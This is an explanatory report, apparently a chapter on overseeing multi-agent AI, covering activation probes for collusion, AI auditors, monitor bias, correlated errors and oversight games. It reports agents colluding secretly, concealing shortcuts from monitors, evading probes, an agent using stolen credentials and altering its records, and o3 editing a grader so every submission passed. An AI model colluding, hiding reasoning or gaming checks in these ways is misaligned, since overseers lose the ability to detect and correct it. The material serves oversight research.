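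Suppose an agent earns 1 point for buying the chairs quickly. If it asks for the manager's signature, the purchase takes longer and the agent earns only 0.8. The monitor deducts 1 point whenever it detects a split invoice, and it always detects one that the agent has described in its reasoning. If the agent doesn't mention the split, the monitor detects it with probability q.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
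|---|---|
| Asks for the signature | 0.8 |
| Splits the invoice and writes down why | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Splits the invoice and writes nothing about it | 1 − q |

Before the penalty, both ways of splitting the invoice earned 1 point, so the agent had no reason to conceal anything. With the penalty, the silent split earns more than the honest purchase whenever q is below 0.2. Training with a monitor that catches only 10% of silent splits would therefore teach the agent to conceal them, and the developer would see fewer alarms. If the monitor caught 30%, the honest purchase would earn the most and the penalty would work as intended. Penalties can help, but only if the monitor is also reasonably good at finding misbehaviour that the agent does not describe.

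*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) warns of this danger. The Frontier Model Forum cites the paper as a reason to regard readable reasoning as fragile. Messages between agents carry the same risk. If training penalises agents for discussing a forbidden shortcut, they may learn to use it without discussing it, or to refer to it in terms the monitor doesn't recognise.

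The usual response is to keep the monitor's scores out of training. Frontier Model Forum recommends that, other things being equal, developers avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice" and train it only to produce better outputs and actions. It also does not recommend that companies publish the reasoning, since publishing it would give them a reason to clean it up.

It is hard to keep the monitor's scores out of training completely. If the monitor stops a training run when it detects a split invoice, and the stopped run counts as a failure, the agent is in effect penalized for being detected. Discarding the run instead reduces the pressure to hide the split but does not remove it, because runs in which the agent splits an invoice without writing about it still finish and earn reward. A developer can do better by fixing the task that rewarded the shortcut, for example by having the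 scorer add up all invoices from the same supplier. The agent then gains nothing from splitting the invoice, whether or not it writes about it.

Following the policy has a drawback, because developers must leave one of their best sources of information about bad behaviour out of training. The policy also conflicts with process supervision, which may require feedback on the reasoning itself. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open the possibility that process supervision will be worth the loss of monitorability.

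Keeping reasoning readable may also mean giving up performance. For example, a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by the policy research institute IAPS, calls such a loss a "monitorability tax". A company that accepts it alone could fall behind competitors that do not. IAPS therefore recommends that governments prepare ways to verify compliance with possible domestic or international rules on monitoring reasoning. It also wants outside researchers to develop monitoring methods for new architectures, in case efforts to preserve the existing ones fail.

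## Can a model's internal activations reveal collusion that messages do not?

If an agent's messages and written reasoning stop being informative, an overseer can still examine the numbers its model computes while writing them. This evidence matters most for secret collusion, which agents hide from the overseer.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, warn that secret collusion may limit what text monitors can detect. Suppose colluding agents wrote exactly the same kinds of message as honest agents, and equally often. A monitor that flagged 3% of honest conversations would also flag 3% of colluding ones. A more capable monitor would do no better, because nothing in the text would distinguish the two. The same limit applies if the agents never mention their plan where the monitor can read it. An overseer might still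 catch them from their actions. The chair agents, for example, would still leave two invoices from one supplier, however they worded their messages.

### How an activation probe works

A model's activations, or internal states, are the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, uses 5,120 numbers per token in each layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that learns which combinations of these numbers go with a particular behaviour.

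To train the simplest kind of probe, a researcher collects activations from examples labelled honest or dishonest and fits a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight. The probe's score is the weighted sum of the activations. If a model had only two activations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations of 2 and 1 would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and one with activations of 0.5 and −0.5 would score −0.1. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the agent's state lies along it.

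What a probe learns depends on how the examples differ. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses pairs in which the model gives the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest. It leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so the probe cannot just learn whether the statement is true. But the label then records which instruction the model received. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes of this kind could still separate the two instructions when the response contained no claim to lie about. A high AUROC on such pairs therefore does not show that the probe detects lying.

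Probes trained on larger and more varied datasets have performed well on single agents. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on agents that secretly pursued a side task during their assigned work. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that read only actions.

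In another of their tests, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%, which no monitor could do from the denials alone. The models also had different training, which may have left other traces in their activations that helped the probe.

### From single agents to unknown groups

HELIOS, Rose and colleagues' framework, combines the probe scores of several agents. It treats two or more agents as colluding if they have communicated, directly or through others, and all take an action that the operator considers harmful. The definition does not require intent. Ideally it would also require that the communication caused the harm, but an overseer would have to rerun events without the messages to establish that. Rose and colleagues therefore use correlation instead.

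The overseer must decide whether any group is colluding without knowing which agents to suspect. A system of n agents has 2ⁿ subsets, and 2ⁿ − n − 1 of them contain at least two agents. That makes 4 possible groups for three agents and 1,013 for ten.

A likelihood ratio compares how well two explanations fit the scores. Let x be the agents' scores, p₀(x) their probability density if nobody colludes, and p_G(x) their density if group G colludes. The generalised likelihood-ratio test uses the group that fits best:

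generalised ratio = maximum over all G of p_G(x) / p₀(x)

If the effect of collusion on the scores is unknown, the test also picks the effect that fits best. The averaged version includes every group, with a weight π(G) for how plausible each one was beforehand:

averaged ratio = Σ π(G) × p_G(x) / p₀(x)

With no reason to suspect one group more than another, each weight is 1/(2ⁿ − n − 1).

Suppose three agents have standardised scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.1. Honest agents' scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and we assume that collusion raises the mean to 2 without changing the variance. For an agent with score x, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

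½x² − ½(x − 2)² = 2x − 2

This gives 2.0, 1.6 and −1.8 for the three agents. If their scores are independent, a group's log ratio is the sum of its members' log ratios.

| Group | Log-likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 3.6 | 36.6 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| All three | 1.8 | 6.0 |

The best-supported group is agents 1 and 2, so the generalised ratio is about 37, and the averaged ratio is about 11. Neither ratio gives the odds that the agents colluded, because those odds also depend on how common collusion is. The generalised test selects the best-supported of four groups after the scores are known, so its alarm threshold has to account for that selection. Three honest agents would produce a group with a log ratio of at least 3.6 in about 1% of runs.

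### Why no single test is known to be best

If the overseer suspected one particular group and knew exactly how collusion would change its scores, it could use the likelihood-ratio test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false positive rate catches more collusion. Rose and colleagues know of no test with this guarantee for an unknown group, and they doubt that one exists.

Collusion is difficult to test for because it might produce a few strong signals or many weak ones. Suppose ten agents all score 1.0. The highest score is unremarkable, since the highest of ten honest scores averages about 1.5, but the total of 10 is more than three standard deviations above the honest average. If instead one agent scores 4.0 and the other nine score 0, the total is only 1.3 standard deviations above the honest average, but an honest agent would almost never score 4.0. A test based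 on the highest score would catch only the second case, and a test based on the total would catch only the first.

Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, proved a related result for a signal of unknown position and length in a noisy series. Taking the maximum over all possible stretches was optimal only for the shortest signals, while averaging was optimal for longer ones and only slightly worse for the shortest. This does not settle which test to use for agents, because colluding agents do not have to be neighbours in a series.

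*On combinatorial testing problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2010) studies unknown groups more directly. If the overseer knows the shift and the size of the group, and every group of that size is equally likely, the averaged test has the lowest total error. In practice the overseer knows neither. The paper also shows that some groups are nearly impossible to detect. If two agents collude and each one's score shifts by 0.75 standard deviations, any test's false positive rate and average miss rate add up to at least 50%, compared with 100% for guessing.

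### The NARCBench results

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench, in which two of four agents normally collude after agreeing a plan on a private channel. It has three tiers:

- **Core** contains 50 committee decisions in 17 fields. In one, two members of a hospital committee secretly favour a patient because a major donor has asked them to.
- **Transfer** contains six other kinds of group work, including code review, stock recommendations and research reports.
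- **Stego** is a game of blackjack in which one agent counts cards and secretly signals to a partner through ordinary table talk.

The researchers ran every scenario with and without collusion. They trained a separate probe for each of four open-weight models, using only the committee decisions, then applied each probe to the other tiers without retraining.

They combined the agents' scores in five ways. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Each is equivalent to a generalised likelihood-ratio test under simplifying assumptions, such as exactly two colluders for Deception Split. The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier trained on the average and spread of the scores. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and trains a classifier on all their activations together, while Activation Alignment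 measures how similar the agents' activations are. These are the AUROCs of the best method in each case:

| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The Transfer figure for GPT-OSS covers only three of the six kinds of work, because the model refused the others or its attempts failed the researchers' checks.

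The table makes the probes look better than they would be in practice, because it reports the best method chosen after the results were known. An overseer has to choose a method beforehand. On the blackjack task with GPT-OSS, the five methods scored from 0.40 to 0.99. Activation Alignment was the best there, but it was the worst of the five on the Transfer tasks for each of the other three models.

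A detector with a good AUROC can also miss most collusion when few false positives are allowed. On the Transfer tasks, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a false positive rate of 1%. When Rose and colleagues put two colluders among eight Qwen agents instead of four, the best Transfer AUROC was 0.64, although detection in blackjack remained almost perfect.

Evidence from several rounds could strengthen the alarm. The overseer can multiply the likelihood ratios between two fully specified explanations from round to round. If it raises an alarm only when the product reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the run lasts. Rose and colleagues describe such a test but leave trying it to future work.

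### Did the blackjack messages reveal nothing?

Rose and colleagues also gave the table talk to AI monitors. There were 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

| Text monitor | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, told to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
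| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples from the committee task | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples of this kind of signalling | 20 | 0 |

The last row shows that the text contained enough evidence to separate the games, so blackjack does not demonstrate a true limit on detecting collusion from text. The probes had the advantage of needing no examples of card counting. When Claude was given examples from the committee task the probes had learned from, it caught just over half of the colluding games.

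### Collusion that nobody instructed

The colluding agents in NARCBench are told to collude, so Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on a task from another research group, in which two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds. A fault in the task prevents the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, but they sometimes approve the work anyway.

At least one agent did this in 229 of 480 rounds, but the agents explicitly mentioned coordinating in only 2 of those 229. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods did no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion. This may partly explain why so few rounds contained explicit coordination.

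However, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) later tested the other group's published episodes and found that the agents discussed the collusion openly. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.89, while the researchers' own probe scored 0.50. Rose and colleagues had generated new runs of the task and searched only the agents' justifications and reflections, which may explain the difference. Either way, the rate of 2 in 229 does not generalize to all colluding agents.

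### Do probes detect collusion or the instruction to collude?

In NARCBench, every colluder received an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, regardless of whether the agent decided to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that receive the instruction and refuse it.

The researchers reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents. The refusers got the same secret instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying they had decided not to take part. Other agents used a private channel for an honest purpose. Each instruction came in five wordings, and the researchers tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data.

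They also rebuilt a detector from *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026). It averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations are too far from that average.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' method: colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| Distance from normal: colluders against uninstructed agents | 0.93 |
| Distance from normal: colluders against refusers | 0.57 |
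| Probe retrained with refusers as honest examples: colluders against refusers | 1.00 |
| The same retrained probe, with the instruction removed | 0.61 |

Neither published method could reliably tell colluders from refusers. At its chosen threshold, the distance detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

The retrained probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, but it could have been detecting the extra instruction in the refusers' context rather than their decision. To test this, the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages, then ran the model over the same public messages again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. On a code-review task and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction did not explain all of the probe's performance.

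Removing text also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could account for part of the fall. Another comparison avoids this by leaving the text in place. Some colluders never acted on their instruction, either in private or in the vote. The retrained probe still flagged 59% of those runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which the colluders did act. The alarm usually went off in the same round the instruction arrived.

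Mohsin and Rahman identify two other reasons why published results may look too good. The first is that a monitor that scores a run after the vote can see the outcome. A rule that flags any run with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion, but it can't be used before the vote. Their two AI judges scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench's committee tier has this flaw. Rose and colleagues say in one place that they took their measurements at the final recommendation and in another that they took them during the earlier discussion, so it is hard to tell how much their result depends on the timing. The blackjack game has no vote that could reveal the outcome.

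The other problem concerns comparisons with text monitors, because the retrained probe's 86% came largely from access to a secret instruction that those monitors never saw. Text monitors were also limited because, in 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that knew which option every agent had supported in every public message, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. They treat this as an upper bound on what the public record can reveal, but it cannot be a bound on all text monitors, since one of their AI judges caught 25% under the same conditions, presumably from other cues.

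### What survived the controls

Probes can detect something about an agent's own decision to collude or refuse. Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. They then trained a probe to separate the agents that colluded from those that refused. Both groups had the same prompt, so the probe could not rely on the instruction to tell them apart. It scored 0.98 on new scenarios. On the original colluders and refusers it scored 0.93, which fell to 0.73 when the instruction was removed.

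The best version of this decision probe still caught only 45% of attempts at a false positive rate of 1%, and adding more examples of agents that joined did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement of any kind.

The researchers also fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies, so that the goal to collude was in the model's weights and not in any prompt. These agents voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while the unmodified model never did. The retrained probe distinguished them from agents fine-tuned on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC was 0.991 on messages written before any of the colluders had publicly argued for their option.

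The thresholds did not carry over. The retrained probe flagged every run with the implanted goal, but also 21% to 28% of the harmless runs. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the implanted goal. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probes may have responded to traces of the colluders' writing style rather than to a goal.

Mohsin and Rahman also altered activations while the agents were writing. Removing the probe's direction from colluders' activations cut their success rate from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction did not reduce it. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) similarly found in single models that a signal useful for detecting deception may not control it.

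Mohsin and Rahman interpret their results to mean that the probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. The results fit this interpretation, which would narrow the use of probes. An overseer who can read all the agents' instructions could find a collusive one without probes. Probes would add more when the overseer cannot see where the goal came from, for example if an attacker has slipped an instruction into an agent's input or the agent acquired the goal in training.

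Agents might also learn to evade the probes. When the researchers warned agents about the monitor and told colluders to evade it, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. But these agents were only prompted to evade the monitor, and agents trained against a probe could be harder to catch.

### Access to every agent's model

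Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes the probes as relatively cheap and simple to run, but they need access to the models' internal activations. Companies that run their own models have this access, as does anyone using open-weight models. Customers who use a closed model through an API normally don't have it, although the provider could run the probes for them. OpenAI could in principle have used probes on the agents in the July incident, since it was running all of them.

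The methods that compare agents need scores for the whole group. These are difficult to get when the agents belong to different organisations, because each provider would have to run a suitable probe and share the results. A probe trained on one model also cannot be applied directly to another, because the two models' activations may differ in number and meaning.

Missing scores weaken the evidence quickly. If agent 2 in the three-agent example ran on another company's closed model, the overseer would have only agent 1's score as evidence that the two were colluding. The log-likelihood ratio for the pair would fall from 3.6 to 2.0, and the likelihood ratio from about 37 to about 7.

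## Can AI monitors judge agents as capable as themselves, or more capable?

The third condition for interaction monitoring is a reliable monitor. People cannot read most of the record, so an AI model usually has to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one frontier agent to monitor another. The monitor is then often about as capable as the agent it watches, and may be a copy of the same model.

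### AI analysts in the July investigation

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to work out what the agents in the July 2026 incident had done. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed their own sub-agents. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the work used about $400,000 in free API credits.

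The analysts made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had altered their own records found 96 transcripts, but it missed the alterations by the agent that founded the message board. Spot checks were difficult because the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and a message or piece of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

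GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board, even though that approval came from the other agents taking part in the attack.

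The investigators also could not rule out that their AI analysts were deceiving them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest on an unreleased OpenAI research model. So the model reading the transcripts had itself cooperated in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged it to protect the other agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they were not confident they would have detected any.

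The investigators used the analysts anyway because the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without them. Better prompts reduced some of the problems. The investigators also read selected excerpts themselves and traced messages back to the agents that wrote them, so their main findings did not rely only on the analysts' summaries. Still, they are less sure of their account than they would be for an incident small enough to investigate by hand.

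### How much do AI auditors catch?

The July investigation had no labels to check against, so nobody knows what share of the misbehaviour the analysts missed. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how much AI auditors miss on MALT, a METR dataset of agents working on software and research tasks, in which human reviewers had labelled cases of misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's 2025 test of AI auditors on MALT, using two of the original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

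At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 noticed that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and edited the scoring function so that every submission passed. All the auditors recognised this as cheating. Most of the sandbagging agents had been told to sabotage the task, and METR had removed those instructions from their reasoning. An agent that sandbagged for its own reasons might leave different evidence.

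Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. The arithmetic shows why. Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with these rates would flag 160 of them, along with 490 harmless transcripts. Most of the flags would be wrong and 40 cases would go unnoticed, but someone who knew the two error rates could still recover the true frequency:

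frequency = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. The correction works only if the error rates measured in the test also hold for the new transcripts.

The results are weaker evidence about how well auditors judge equally capable agents. MALT dates from October 2025, so the newer auditors were reading the work of older models such as o3. The test also depends on human labels, so if an auditor finds cheating that the reviewers overlooked, it counts as a false alarm.

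Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A working monitoring system needs to count a refusal as an unread transcript, or it will treat that transcript as clean.

Human review can make up for some of what an AI auditor misses. When Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three saboteur models, the automated auditor alone identified only one. A person found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most concerning, so the scores were useful for choosing what to read.

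People may be less help when the work is hard to judge. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier benchmark on which people had difficulty telling sabotaged AI research code from the original. The researchers had many AI agents look in parallel for different, narrowly defined kinds of sabotage. AUROC was about 0.09 higher than with a single AI judge, but the difference was within the noise.

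### Does a model go easy on itself?

Using the same model as agent and monitor is convenient, and coding agents often review their own work before submitting it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in its next response.

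When models rated whether code was correct, their baseline ratings separated working from broken patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when models gave the rating in the next response and to 0.89 when they gave it in the same response, mainly because they rated broken code too highly. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably remove the bias.

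The bias depended on the format of the conversation and was largest when the model really had produced the action. Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias. Developers can therefore avoid the problem fairly easily by putting the transcript in a new conversation and giving it to the monitor as material to review, even if the monitor is the same model as the agent.

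The bias is also easy to overlook in testing, because developers often test monitors on stored examples from people or other models, where it is weak or absent. A self-review prompt can then look nearly as good as a separate monitor but perform much worse when the model reviews its own actions.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

A new conversation doesn't help if the monitor lacks the knowledge or perception needed to see the mistake. In the loan example, the reading agent misread $1.8 million as $18 million. If the decimal point was faint and the monitor used the same model, it might misread the accounts the same way and confirm the wrong figure. Such a monitor has a better chance of catching deliberate misbehaviour, because the agent may write down what it is doing.

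Using a different model as the monitor helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the source of Reid and colleagues' 60% figure, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions, models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice among the wrong answers. On a second set, whose questions mostly had more answer options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Sharing a company or a basic architecture each added 7 or 8 percentage points on that set. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

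Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers when its own were wrong. A monitor overseeing a more capable agent could likewise miss errors it shares with the agent and flag correct work that is beyond its own ability.

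The bias extends beyond models from one company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

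### How much correlation matters

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from similar mistakes. To apply this to oversight, suppose an agent mistakes a forbidden action for a permitted one in a share p₁ of cases, and the monitor makes the same kind of mistake in a share p₂.

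| Error rate of each model | Correlation | Both wrong | Share of agent's errors the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 6.4% | 36% |

The error rates in this table are invented, but Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations, which are 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, switching to a different family reduces undetected errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates instead reduces undetected errors to 4.2%. So it may be better to choose the more accurate monitor, even if it comes from the same family as the agent.

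The last row shows what could happen if models become more accurate and their remaining errors become more alike, as Kim's and Goel's groups found. Fewer errors go undetected than at the 20% error rate, but mostly because the agent makes fewer errors. The monitor catches only about a third of them.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models of very different sizes on five sets of true and false claims. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 come from activation probes, which read the models' judgements from their internal states. Pairs from different families had the lower correlation, but they accepted the same false claim almost as often as pairs from the same family (8.9% of cases compared with 9.8%). With another type of probe, they did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing the particular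 pair than by checking which companies made the models.

Probes lowered false agreement from 13.3% with the models' text answers to 9.1%, but this was because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the text answers, so adding a probe to a text monitor does not guarantee an independent check.

An overseer can find some shared errors without an answer key by asking each model, in separate questions, whether the chair purchase was within the $10,000 limit and whether it was above the limit. Exactly one of these claims is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, and two models that accept both have made the same error. The share of such pairs of claims on which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues call it the consistency floor. It misses cases in which both models confidently accept the false claim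 and reject the true one, because those answers look the same as correct ones. Models trained to be consistent will produce more of these cases.

### Would a panel of monitors be better?

An operator could have several monitors vote on each transcript, but correlation limits the benefit here too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The effective number of independent votes from k judges, whose errors have an average correlation of r, is

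effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. If their errors had been independent, unanimous errors would have been extremely rare. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the annotators often disagreed too. But Kohli found the difficulty of the items explained little of the panel's shortfall.

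A product-labelling study, *SynthAVE* (2026), reports a more favourable result. Its panel of 21 judges outperformed each of its members, even though it also amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, and adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel. A small panel of accurate models from different families may therefore be worthwhile, while ten copies of one model would mostly duplicate each other's judgements.

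All these studies used short questions, claims or product descriptions. Reading a long transcript adds other sources of error, such as losing track of an earlier message. Two copies of a model might make such errors at different points, so their errors could be less correlated on transcripts. Their errors could also be more correlated if reading the transcript leads both copies to accept the agent's viewpoint, as happened in the July investigation.

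### Oversight as a game

The correlation studies compare models on the same questions, but an agent that wants to avoid detection will adapt to its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

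chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. Its chance falls to 36% if the Houdini is rated 100 points higher, and to 9% if the Houdini is rated 400 points higher.

Each model has three ratings: one for its general ability, one for playing the Guard in a particular game and one for playing the Houdini. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They assume that general ability g affects the rating in a game in three stages:

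- Up to a threshold g₁, the model cannot really play, and its rating stays at a minimum E₁.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁), so each extra point of general ability adds α points.
- From g₂ upwards, the model has mastered the game, and its rating stays at a maximum E₂.

Engels and colleagues first checked this pattern on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can always win, so a model that has worked this out gains nothing from being more intelligent. The researchers had models write programs to play the game. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability among those in the middle, and levelled off among the strongest.

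They then tested four games meant to resemble oversight. In Mafia, five villagers discuss who among them is the secret killer and vote to remove a suspect. In Debate, a judge decides which of two AI debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides harmful behaviour in a program that must still pass its ordinary tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens and decides who won.

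| Game | As general ability rises, the Guard's rating | As general ability rises, the Houdini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the Houdini's | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Backdoor Code | Stays nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays about the same |

The slope α determines whether oversight becomes easier or harder as both sides improve. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini start with equal ratings in a game, and both models then gain 200 points of general ability. If the Guard's slope is 0.5 and the Houdini's is 1, the Guard gains 100 points in the game and the Houdini gains 200. The Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%, although the difference in general ability has not changed. If the slopes were swapped, its chance would rise to 64%.

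Backdoor Code's slopes therefore look the most worrying for overseers, but more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder for the Guard to find than those from weaker models. The Houdini's rating might therefore level off once nearly every model can write a working backdoor. One of Debate's four question sets is also an exception, since the judge's rating on it hardly improved with general ability.

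The starting ratings matter as well as the slopes, and an overseer can change the starting ratings by giving the monitor more information. In the earlier sabotage test, letting the monitor read the agent's chain of thought made far more difference than replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra. This result is encouraging for weaker monitors, as long as agents keep writing down their plans.

### Does it help to oversee in several steps?

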